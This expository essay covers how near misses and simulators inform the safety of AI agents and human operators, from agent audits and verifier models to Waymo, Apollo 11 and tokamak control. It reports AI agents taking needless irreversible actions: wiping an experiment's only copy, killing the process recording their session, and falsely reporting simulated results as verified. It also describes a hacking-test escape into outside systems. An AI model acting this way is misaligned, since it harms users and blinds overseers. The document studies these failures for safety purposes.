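A separate audit looked for unsafe actions in all the runs, including successful ones, and found 65. None was necessary for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. One agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Another killed the process recording its session. The benchmark scored both runs as solved. These were test environments, but an agent trained on those scores would have received full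 reward for both.

The 65 actions occurred in at most 2.6% of the 2,518 runs. The true figure is uncertain because language models made the final judgments, and two of them disagreed more on this question than on any other.

Language models might be able to read the logs instead of people. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best result was 26.8% in software repair and 32.3% in command-line work. Allowing an error of three steps either way raised GPT-5.5's software score from 21.9% to 48.7%, so the models were often close. They did better on the much shorter biology runs, where the best result was 63.2%. Newer models have since overtaken all six and may do better at this task.

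Deciding whether a run had failed was easier, but the models made different kinds of errors. In software repair, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failed runs. A company that used either model to count failures would get a very inaccurate count.

Logs often contain evidence of a mistake before the run fails. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. In one case, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. No human has yet independently checked the annotations, but in the cases where a human had earlier labeled the step at which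 the run went wrong, Claude's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time.

### A small model that finds mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to read a run and label each step correct or incorrect. They first trained it to imitate 1,904 worked analyses that a larger model had written with access to the human labels. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding Scout when its own analyses matched those labels.

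The choice of reward mattered, because most steps are correct. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that Scout leaves alone and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it catches. Averaging the two would give 0.5 to a verifier that approves everything and catches nothing. For failed runs, the researchers multiplied them instead:

$$r = 0.7 \times R_c R_i + 0.3 \times V$$

$V$ is 1 if the verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise. For a failed run with 27 correct steps and 3 mistakes, a verifier that approves everything now scores 0. A verifier that catches two of the mistakes and wrongly flags three correct steps has $R_c = 0.89$ and $R_i = 0.67$, and scores about 0.71.

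Scout located first mistakes better than the frontier models, including in biology, on which it had not been trained. The researchers then used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a command-line benchmark, from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software one and from 50.1% to 53.2% on the biology one. When they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose instead, success was 84.3% on the command-line benchmark and 75.8% on the software one.

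An agent that gets only one attempt can't benefit in this way, because it has no others to choose from. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could interrupt a run as soon as it detects a mistake, which would suit such an agent much better, but they did not test this. They also did not measure whether using Scout to choose between attempts reduces unsafe actions. For now, the clearest use for such a verifier is in training, where it could penalize the step that went wrong even when the run as a whole succeeded.

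### What companies share and what they must report

Each developer can search its own logs, but other companies can learn from a near miss only if someone shares it with them. The Agent Incident Registry is the closest thing to a shared record, and it contains almost no near misses. Of its 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, only five caused no harm. Kumar and colleagues built the registry from public sources, and companies seldom publicize a failure that a safeguard stopped. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources did not describe how any safeguard had performed.

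The registry also has 285 records of vulnerabilities and research demonstrations, only five of which did harm. These resemble near misses, but researchers went looking for them, mostly with attacks in mind. The registry is therefore more useful for designing tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with a well-known set of 1,054 agent security tests and found that every one involved an attacker, so none covered an agent that deletes the wrong directory on its own. (Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.)

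Legal reporting duties cover even less of this ground. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute lists four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission;
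- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model.

The remaining kind is a true near miss, because nobody has to be hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Ordinary agent failures fall well outside the statute. Neither the deletion of PocketOS's database nor any of the 65 unsafe actions in Rahman and colleagues' audit would qualify.

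New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have covered more near misses, including critical failures of a developer's controls that gave evidence of increased risk. Later amendments brought the definition of a reportable incident close to California's.

SB 53 protects people who report their employer's failures. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees in certain safety roles who disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and it exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Aviation's ASRS also spares pilots a penalty for honest mistakes they report themselves, but SB 53 offers developers no equivalent. A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million if it fails to report a qualifying incident, but gains no immunity if it volunteers a minor one. An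 agent has no license to lose, so its log records its mistakes well enough. The company that owns the log is more likely to be reluctant to share it, because it has to consider lawsuits, competitors and its customers' private data.

### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Waymo's driverless cars are a test of what happens when close calls do come to light. The cars are not language-model agents, but they can't start over after a mistake, and the whole fleet can receive a fix within days. Texas requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus showing its red lights on an undivided road like the one in the best-documented case. The Austin school district fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News, so outsiders could see Waymo's violations whether or not the company reported them.

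By December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases since the start of the school year in which Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses (Reuters, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). In one, a robotaxi drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to School Bus Fleet. After Waymo assured the school district on November 5 that software updates were in place, the district recorded five more violations and demanded that Waymo stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off.

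Waymo declined. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that on December 5 the company announced a recall, which for software means an official record of an update, and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. If the 19 violations include the five after Waymo's letter, the rate was about the same before and after it, with 14 in the roughly eleven weeks before and five in at most a month after. Some of the later five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, that it had finished updating the fleet on November 17.

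If the fix had not worked and violations had continued at the earlier rate of a little more than one a week, there would have been only about a 2% chance of three school weeks without any. So Waymo could have tested the fix fairly quickly, with a human driver behind the wheel during school hours.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with no one inside came upon a school bus loading students. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

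This time the car stopped correctly, but one wrong answer from the remote assistant, who was meant to be an extra safeguard, was enough to cancel the stop. An update that only improved the car's recognition of buses would not have prevented this. Waymo would also have had to change how the car handles a doubtful answer, for example by making it wait until the stop arms fold in.

Another violation followed two days later, and the NTSB added one from March 25 to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

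That is damaging, but it doesn't prove that the update achieved nothing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total count is not public, so outsiders can't compare the rates before and after the update, and Waymo was expanding throughout. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. A later change may have worked, but the lack of citations could also reflect summer school closures or violations that nobody saw.

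Waymo also said that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that none of the incidents under review had involved a collision, according to EVMagz. The lack of collisions is less reassuring than it sounds, because Austin and Atlanta together had recorded 25 passings, and that many without a collision is compatible with a collision rate of up to 11% per passing.

The reports did lead to changes, and these came much faster than the change to the helicopter route near Reagan airport. Waymo updated its whole fleet within weeks of the first federal inquiry. But there was no independent check on the repair while the cars kept driving. The school district had the video but no power to keep the cars away from its buses. Waymo judged its own fix, and NHTSA opened its review almost a year after the fix was installed.

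## How human operators train in simulators

In a simulator, an organization can stage a dangerous event whenever it likes instead of waiting for a near miss to learn from. Pilots, surgeons, astronauts and nuclear operators all train this way. Nuclear plant simulators became much more realistic after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

The most obvious benefit of simulators is practice with rare events. Malignant hyperthermia, a life-threatening reaction to certain anesthetics, is so uncommon that many anesthetists never see a case, but a team can rehearse one on a manikin. Lamé and Dixon-Woods (2020), in *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety*, note that researchers can repeat such an event as often as they want and vary the conditions. Trainees can also fail without harming a patient, so they can learn how long is too long to wait before acting.

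Simulations can expose gaps in procedures that look complete on paper. One emergency department ran unannounced drills during normal shifts and found previously unnoticed hazards. Simulations also let teams practice working together. In a study that Lamé and Dixon-Woods describe, researchers gave each member of 20 six-person surgical teams a useful fact that the other five lacked. The members failed to share 38% of these facts, a problem that a surgeon practicing alone would not have discovered.

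### The Apollo 11 alarm rehearsal

Before the first crewed Moon landing in July 1969, the controllers in Houston had no earlier landing to learn from, so Dick Koos, a simulation supervisor, invented failures for them to practice on. Eugene Kranz, the flight director, described the training in a 1999 interview for the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project. In the last month before launch, Koos concentrated on the final part of the descent, when an abort could come too late to save the crew. The controllers also had to allow for data that was about three seconds old. For a couple of weeks in the simulator, they either waited too long and crashed or aborted unnecessarily.

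On July 5, eleven days before launch, Koos triggered a computer alarm with the code 1201. (Hersch's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* gives this date; some participants remembered it differently.) Steve Bales, the guidance officer, had never seen the alarm in training and called an abort. The controllers went into the debriefing thinking they had done everything right, and Kranz recalled telling Koos he was "full of baloney" when Koos disagreed. Koos told them that they should have checked whether the guidance, navigation and thrusters were still working, and aborted only if something else was wrong.

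Kranz nevertheless ordered Bales to work out a rule for every program alarm. Bales phoned late that night to say that Koos had been right, and the team spent four hours the next day practicing with alarms. Jack Garman, a computer specialist who supported Bales from a back room, wrote the rules out by hand and kept them under the glass of his console, according to his recollection in *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms, Dies*. About ten of the roughly 40 alarms required judgment, according to recollections reposted in the pilots' forum thread *Apollo 11*. For those, Garman's rule was essentially to continue if the alarm didn't come too often and nothing else seemed wrong.

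That rule made sense because of how the lander's computer allocated its memory. Adler (1998), in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*, explains that each job needed one of seven small blocks of working memory, and some jobs also needed one of five larger blocks. Alarm 1202 occurred when no small block was free, and alarm 1201 when no large block was free. Either way, the computer restarted itself, resumed the important jobs, such as steering the engine, and dropped the unnecessary ones that had caused the overload. An occasional alarm therefore did little harm. But Kranz's team knew that a worse overload could make the computer halt and wait for instructions, which would have meant an immediate abort unless the lander was already very close to the surface.

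During the real descent, at about 33,500 feet, Neil Armstrong reported a program alarm and then its code, 1202. According to the transcript in *The First Lunar Landing* (Jones, 1995), Houston took 27 seconds from his first call to tell him to continue. In that time, Bales and Garman made the checks Koos had told them to make. At around 3,000 feet the computer produced a 1201 alarm, and Houston answered "Same type. We're Go" after six seconds.

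Because there was only one such landing, nobody can be sure the team would have aborted without the rehearsal. But the same guidance officer had aborted over the same kind of alarm 15 days earlier, which is about as good a comparison as a single event allows.

Koos had found something that the controllers didn't understand, though he had not predicted what would go wrong on the Moon. The controllers turned his finding into a rule that covered a whole class of alarms, whatever set them off. A rehearsal for an operation that nobody has done before probably can't do more than that. But the lesson did not reach everyone who needed it. Buzz Aldrin, who was watching the computer inside the lander, told Jones that nobody had explained to him which alarms were safe to ignore, and that he was "very much in the dark" when they came up.

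### Red Flag and a pilot's first ten missions

Since 1975 the US Air Force has run Red Flag, an exercise at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in which pilots fly real aircraft against a simulated enemy. As Rusing (1980) describes in *Prepare the Fighter Force*, visiting squadrons form the Blue force and receive a new scenario each day, while the Red force defends the range with radars, simulated missile and gun sites, and "Aggressor" pilots who fly as the enemy would. The officers who designed Red Flag rejected a suggestion to also use it for readiness inspections, because commanders would then make their crews fly to pass instead of to learn.

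The exercise rests on the claim that pilots' first combat missions are their most dangerous. The Air Force lost about 1,737 aircraft in combat during the Vietnam War, and Byrnes writes in *Red Flag* that a study found the danger was greatest in the first ten combat sorties. Rusing quotes a similar claim, based on evidence from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, that most losses came in the first eight to ten missions. The reasoning was that pilots who flew their "first ten" in Nevada would already be past the most dangerous period when they went to war.

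The best early figures measure a pilot's risk of death per "decisive combat" rather than per mission. A combat was decisive if the pilot either shot down an enemy or lost his own life. *Systems Analysis Problems of Limited War* (Weiss, 1966) estimated the risk in a pilot's first, second and later decisive combats, using records of American, French and German pilots in the First World War and of one German fighter wing in the Second. The risk fell about twentyfold over the first five. It settled at about 2% per decisive combat after ten, according to *Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning* (Millikan and Frick, 1970), a review of the evidence for the Air Force. Many missions involved no decisive combat, so a pilot's tenth could come long after his tenth mission.

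A falling death rate doesn't show that pilots were learning, either. Suppose half of all new pilots are weak and die in 60% of their decisive combats, the other half are strong and die in 2%, and nobody ever improves. The death rate is 31% in the first combat. By the fifth, most of the weak pilots are dead and the rate among the survivors is under 4%. By the eleventh it is 2%. Weiss called this explanation the survival of the fittest and thought it more likely than a twentyfold improvement in five fights. Millikan and Frick suspected that both selection and learning were present, but called the evidence for learning inconclusive. They thought controlled simulation might be the only way to settle the question, since subjects have to stay alive to show whether they have improved.

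If pilots were mainly learning in combat, ten realistic missions in Nevada should give them much of the same protection. If combat was mainly removing weak pilots, ten missions would not make them strong, but instructors could still use the exercise to identify pilots who needed more training or a different job.

A better argument for Red Flag than the ten-mission figure is that an exercise can fill specific gaps in pilots' experience. Project Red Baron, the Air Force's study of air combat in Vietnam, found that pilots who were shot down had rarely seen the aircraft that attacked them, according to Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report*. Few had any experience against small, agile fighters like the enemy's before they met them in combat.

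Evidence that such training helps pilots win fights is encouraging but weak. The US Navy started its Top Gun school in 1969, and Tirpak reports that the Navy's ratio of victories to losses rose sharply over the rest of the war. However, opponents and weapons also changed in those years, and pilots were not assigned to the training at random. Moody Suter, who promoted Red Flag within the Air Force, admitted from the start that its results might never be measured.

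### Measuring what transfers

For skills that people can safely practice in the real system, there is a simple measure. The transfer effectiveness ratio is the amount of real practice that each hour in the simulator saves:

$$\text{TER} = \frac{T_c - T_s}{S}$$

Here $T_c$ is the average real practice time trainees need to reach a fixed standard without the simulator, $T_s$ is the same average for trainees who used the simulator first, and $S$ is the hours they spent in it. A ratio of 0.5 means two simulator hours replace one real hour. A negative ratio means the simulator increased the real practice time trainees needed.

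Povenmire and Roscoe (1973), in *Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, gave groups of student pilots different amounts of time in a basic trainer and counted the flight hours they then needed to pass their final check:

| Hours in trainer | Average flight hours needed | Flight hours saved per trainer hour | Saved per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
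| 0 | 45.4 | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more flying time than they took, but the last four saved less than one flight hour in total. If an hour in the trainer costs a third as much as an hour in the air, a flight school should stop trainer sessions at around seven hours, even though the overall ratio still looks good at eleven. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the diminishing returns make sense. *Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness* (Hays, Jacobs and colleagues, 1992) later reviewed 26 experiments and found that jet pilots who trained in both simulators and aircraft consistently did better than those who trained only in aircraft.

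Researchers have also tested simulator training in surgery. In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (2002), Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues randomly assigned 16 surgical residents to standard training with or without practice on a virtual-reality simulator. Each resident then performed part of a real gallbladder removal, and the surgeons who scored the videos did not know who had used the simulator. The simulator group worked 29% faster and made about a sixth as many errors. The trial was small, but it measured the residents' skill on patients rather than on the simulator.

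The ratio can't be calculated for the events that matter most here. No airline has a comparison group that learned to handle catastrophic failures by experiencing them, so $T_c$ doesn't exist. Researchers can instead test people in a second simulation, which can still reveal training that doesn't work. Lamé and Dixon-Woods describe a trial in which anesthesiologists took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up when a colleague makes a mistake. In simulated operations afterward, they spoke up no more than a control group that had not yet taken the workshop. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the second simulation may leave out the same things as the first.

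### When practice teaches the wrong thing

Negative transfer happens when training makes people perform worse in the real situation than they would have without it. Before the Aggressors arrived, F-4 crews practiced dogfighting mostly against other F-4s, which were large and easy to see. Some then tried a defensive move in which the pilot turned away from an attacker, leveled out and accelerated. This was promising against another F-4. The crews learned in training over Nevada, rather than in combat, that it was often a disaster against the Aggressors' smaller, more agile jets, which could slow down, turn inside the F-4 and fire.

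On November 12, 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York's Kennedy airport behind a Boeing 747 and flew into the 747's turbulent wake. The first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals hard to one side and then the other several times in about seven seconds. The tail fin broke off, and the crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The NTSB concluded in 2004 that his rudder movements had been unnecessary and excessive. They had put about twice as much load on the fin as its designers expected in service.

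American Airlines had trained its pilots to recover from extreme rolls. In one simulator exercise, another aircraft's wake rolled the airliner past 90 degrees, and the simulator temporarily weakened the pilot's controls so that the roll would become that steep. The NTSB thought this could have given Flight 587's first officer an exaggerated idea of what a wake does to a large airliner and taught him to use the controls in a way that would produce a very different response in flight. At the speed Flight 587 was flying, the A300's pedals needed to move only about an inch to command all the available rudder. The simulator did not show what those movements would do to the tail. It calculated how the aircraft moved but not whether its structure would hold, so a trainee could repeat the mistake that destroyed Flight 587 and see a successful recovery.

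A captain who had flown with the first officer years earlier remembered that he used the rudder aggressively in another aircraft's wake and insisted the program had taught him to. But the training can't be the whole explanation, because many other pilots took the course and never broke an aircraft. The NTSB named both the program and the A300's sensitive rudder controls as contributing factors.

A simulator can also leave out the condition that causes the trouble, as happened on Apollo 11. The computer's overload came from the rendezvous radar, which the astronauts would need to find the command module if they aborted. One of the radar's switches was set so that useless data kept interrupting the computer. Hersch writes that simulations had never fully tested the computer's ability to handle both radars at once. Paul Fjeld, a contributor to Jones's commentary, thinks the crew set the switch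 that way because they had been trained to. Armstrong had spent 285 hours in lunar module simulators and Aldrin 332, and more hours of the same kind would not have helped.

Aldrin also could not remember ever practicing with a radio that cut in and out. In training, it had either worked or failed. During the descent, the signal kept dropping and returning, and he could not tell whether Houston was still monitoring them. This distracted him even before the alarms began.

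### What trainees already know

Human trainees know a great deal before they enter a simulator, unlike an AI agent that learns a task entirely inside one. A student pilot needs only a few dozen hours of practice partly because she has spent her life watching objects move and fall. Professional experience also matters. Lamé and Dixon-Woods describe a study of 47 teams in 24 emergency departments that treated a simulated child with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After adjustment for other factors, only the team's average years of experience predicted how closely it followed the treatment guideline. More experienced teams may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that people trained in simulators owe some of their skill to earlier experience.

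Trainees also know that the exercise is artificial, and they need to know this because simulator training deliberately includes far more failures than real operation. Suppose half of all training runs contain a serious fault, compared with one real flight in 1,000. A certain warning always appears when there is such a fault, but also appears in 1% of runs or flights without one. In the simulator, the warning is correct about 99% of the time, but in flight it is a false alarm about ten times out of eleven. A trainee who has learned in the simulator to abort whenever the warning appears will therefore usually be wrong to abort in flight.

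Armstrong made this adjustment consciously. After the flight he said that crews in simulations were "spring-loaded to the abort position" because they saw so many failures, whereas in the real descent he and Aldrin had been set on landing. Aldrin added that in a simulation the trainers are teaching a particular response, and the crew wants to get it right.

That knowledge can also make people accept more risk than they would in training. In rehearsals, the team had normally landed before the first low-fuel warning. During the real landing, the warning came while Armstrong was still looking for a place to land. With 30 seconds of fuel left, Kranz decided not to call an abort whatever happened, because the crew was close enough to the surface to try landing. The lander touched down as the controller was about to call 15 seconds. Kranz may have judged the risk well, but the landing was also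 a near miss.

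## Training AI agents in simulators and learned models of the world

An AI controller may train for the equivalent of years in a simulator and have no other experience. In principle, its worst failures could all happen there, before it starts the real task. But it has only become competent in the simulator, and how useful that is depends on how the simulator differs from the real system.

### From the simulator to the real system

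Engineers first write a simulator, a program that calculates how the real system responds to each action, including its delays and sensor noise. They train a policy in the simulator by reinforcement learning. Then they freeze the policy, so that it stops learning, and connect it to the real sensors and controls. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer because the policy gets no practice on the real system.

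The simulator's settings will never be exactly right. Take a self-driving car that has to stop for an obstacle from a speed *v* of 20 meters per second. If $\mu$ is the friction between tires and road and *g* is gravity, the car needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

If the simulator always sets the friction coefficient $\mu$ to 0.7, the policy can learn to start braking 29 meters away. On a real road where $\mu$ is 0.5, the car needs 41 meters to stop, so it hits the obstacle.

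The usual remedy is domain randomization. The simulator draws its uncertain settings afresh at the start of each attempt, and training looks for the policy with the best average reward across all of them:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi,\,\xi}[R(\tau)]\,\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is one draw of the settings from the distribution *p*. If $\mu$ varies between 0.4 and 0.8 and collisions are penalized heavily enough, the policy learns to start braking 51 meters away, or to judge how slippery the road is from the first touch of the brakes. Always braking at 51 meters is too early on most roads. The policy still fails on ice, where $\mu$ may be 0.1 and the car needs 204 meters to stop, because the training range didn't include ice.

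The policy with the highest average can also perform badly in some conditions inside the range. If slippery roads are rare in *p* and the penalty for a collision is modest, that policy may be one that often crashes on slippery roads.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a simulator is slightly wrong at every step. How far off can its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe be?

Total variation is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Suppose that, for every situation and action, the simulated and real distributions of what happens next differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. Then one can imagine running the simulator and the real system side by side, with their random draws linked so that they produce the same next state with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$.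 As long as the two runs match, the policy sees the same things and acts the same way in both. They stay identical for all *H* steps with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$, and only runs that diverge can end in a catastrophe on one side and not on the other. So

$$|P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{sim}}| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H \le H\varepsilon$$

where $P_{\text{real}}$ and $P_{\text{sim}}$ are the chances of a catastrophe in the real system and in the simulator. This is a version of what reinforcement-learning researchers call the simulation lemma.

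With $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and *H* = 200, $H\varepsilon$ is 0.2, so the estimate can be off by up to 20 percentage points, or 18 by the tighter expression. An 18-point error occurs if, for example, every real step has a 0.1% chance of wiping a database and the simulator leaves this out. In that case, 18% of real runs end in catastrophe, but no simulated runs do.

To guarantee an estimate within 1 in 10,000 over 200 steps, the error rate $\varepsilon$ would have to be no more than one in two million. Even if each step had only one correct result, the rule of three implies that engineers would need about six million comparisons with the real system, all matching, to show that the error rate was that low. Those comparisons would also have to come from the situations the policy will meet.

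For many physical systems the bound is far too pessimistic, because total variation treats tiny errors like huge ones. If a real electric current is always 0.01% higher than the simulated one, the two never match exactly, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bound is useless. But a controller that keeps measuring the current can correct this error before it matters. Feedback helps less in computer work, because a wrong assumption about which database is live does not shrink with the next measurement.

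### Controlling fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold plasma, a gas of charged particles, at temperatures high enough for its atoms to fuse. The plasma can touch the wall and damage the machine if the controller fails to confine it.

Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) announced that reinforcement learning could control the plasma in a tokamak, a type of experimental fusion reactor. Working with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, DeepMind trained policies in a simulator of the center's tokamak, TCV, and then ran them on the real machine without further learning. The policies set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once. In the simulator, the researchers varied the plasma's properties within ranges taken from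 earlier experiments. They also ended simulated attempts that reached conditions they knew the simulator modeled poorly, so the policies learned to avoid those conditions.

At 10,000 decisions a second, the $H\varepsilon$ bound would have been too loose to guarantee anything, so the success depended on feedback and on a simulator with the right physics. Failure was also tolerable on TCV, because a discharge lasts a few seconds at most, and after a bad one the engineers can revise the simulator and run another.

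The follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation. The researchers then tested several of their changes in dedicated TCV discharges to check whether the gains in simulation would carry over. When they reused a policy on a new task, it did worse the more that task differed from the old one, and it coped better with large changes in the plasma's current than in its position.

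*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes policies trained to control DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, directly from magnetic sensor readings, without first reconstructing the plasma's shape. During training, researchers varied the temperatures and the level of impurities between attempts and added random noise to every reading at every step. The policies were dependable within the range of this variation and could still work outside it, but less precisely. As of October 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cited work on learned control for six tokamaks, including EAST and HL-3 in China and KSTAR in South Korea, though some of that work was still only in simulation.

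One of those references comes close to the problem of acting once. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Allen Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how to shut a plasma down safely. They learned a model from 311 past discharges, only five of them in the high-performance conditions that matter most for a reactor, and used reinforcement learning to plan shutdowns inside it. Then they raised the plasma current 20% above their baseline and committed to a plan before running the experiment, so the model had to be right in advance. The plasma shut down successfully, but one success with a modest extrapolation is limited evidence.

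SPARC, a compact tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts, is a harder case. It is meant to produce more power from fusion than it takes to sustain the plasma, which *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) still described as a future goal in late August. TCV's simulator could draw on years of TCV discharges, but a machine that has not run has no discharges to compare a simulator with.

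Google DeepMind and CFS formed a partnership to prepare for SPARC's operation using TORAX, a fast plasma simulator (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to NEI Magazine, CFS's teams planned to test their operating plans in millions of virtual experiments before turning SPARC on, and to adapt the plans quickly once the first data arrived. CFS also wants to find out whether learned control can steer the exhaust heat so that no part of the wall gets too hot. The simulations can show which plans fail under the physics in TORAX, but if that physics is wrong, every run will share the error. Engineers will probably learn more about such errors from early, gentler discharges than from more simulations.

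### Learning the simulator from recordings

Engineers can't write equations for everything an agent will encounter. Agents can instead practice in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of their actions.

Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, was trained partly inside a world model, a learned simulation of the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) explains that one network compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the next list from the earlier ones and the player's action. The training data were 2,500 hours of people playing, with their keyboard and mouse actions but no scores, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The agent first learned to imitate the players. It then practiced inside the world model, where a learned reward model scored it and reinforcement learning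 improved its policy.

Dreamer 4 mined diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions, without having played the real game during training. It succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts. That is impressive for a game, where a player can start again, but the success rate is far too low for a job that doesn't allow a second attempt.

Another danger of training inside a learned model is that reinforcement learning favors any action that scores well, even if it does so only because the model is wrong. Suppose training compares 1,000 strategies, each of which causes a disaster in 5% of real attempts. The model predicts this correctly for 990 of them but predicts no disasters for the other ten. Training will choose one of those ten, even though the model is right about 99% of the strategies.

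A learned model can do very well when tested on old recordings and still make poor predictions for the new policy. Engineers can train several models and penalize the policy wherever the models disagree, or keep the simulated runs short and start each from a recorded situation. Both methods help, but models trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake.

### Rare events on the road

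In February 2026, Waymo (2026) described a world model for driving that generates camera images and readings from lidar, the laser scanner its cars use to measure distances. The model can extend a real recording with events that never happened, and can generate rare scenes such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and billions more in simulation, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. An event that happens on average once in a billion miles has an 82% chance of never occurring in 200 million miles of driving.

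The model can produce such events because Waymo built it on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, which had already learned from a huge and varied collection of videos. Those videos include tornadoes, although Waymo's own data does not. The model probably learned a tornado's appearance well from them, but they contain much less information about how flying debris affects lidar readings or how other drivers react to seeing the funnel.

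How could anyone check? Engineers can't compare a simulated tornado drive with a real one, but they can hide something rare that the fleet has met. They could remove every recording of a flooded street, train the model without them, and see how well it predicts those recordings. If it does well on floods and then on several other hidden events, there is some reason to trust it on events that are about as unfamiliar. This is the same idea as Wang and colleagues' 20% increase in plasma current. (Simulating real fatal crashes, as Waymo has also done, gives engineers a record of what actually happened to start from.)

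A learned model of the world is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If a simulated car drives toward a tornado, engineers can investigate why, and the fix may be worth making even if the tornado isn't quite realistic. If the car handles the tornado safely, they know only that it can handle the model's version. To estimate an accident rate from these results, they would also need data from outside the model on how often tornadoes cross roads.

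Developers also have to decide what to simulate. Even a perfect model of the street and the sensors would not have reproduced the January 2026 school-bus violation in Austin unless it included a remote assistant who makes mistakes.

### Sandboxes and imitated tools

A simulator for a computer agent, unlike one for a car, can contain much of the real environment. A *sandbox* is an isolated virtual computer where the agent's commands run on real software. Deleting a folder there has the same effect as on any other computer with the same setup. The simulation's errors come mostly from what the sandbox leaves out, such as colleagues, payment systems and cloud accounts.

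Failures in a simulator do little harm only while they stay inside it, and that isolation can also fail. During a hacking test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents compromised another organization's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes the stricter controls on training and testing that followed.

Developers can't let an untrained agent send real emails or move real money, so they train it on simulated tools. Some write a program that behaves like the real tool, while others ask a language model to make up the tool's replies. *EnvSimBench* (2026) measures how well language models do this. The model receives the current state, the agent's action and the tool's code, and has to predict the new state and what the agent will see. The paper attributes the models' failures to a basic conflict between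 generating plausible text and following the exact logic of software. For example, a language model imitating a database might return a row that the agent deleted forty steps earlier.

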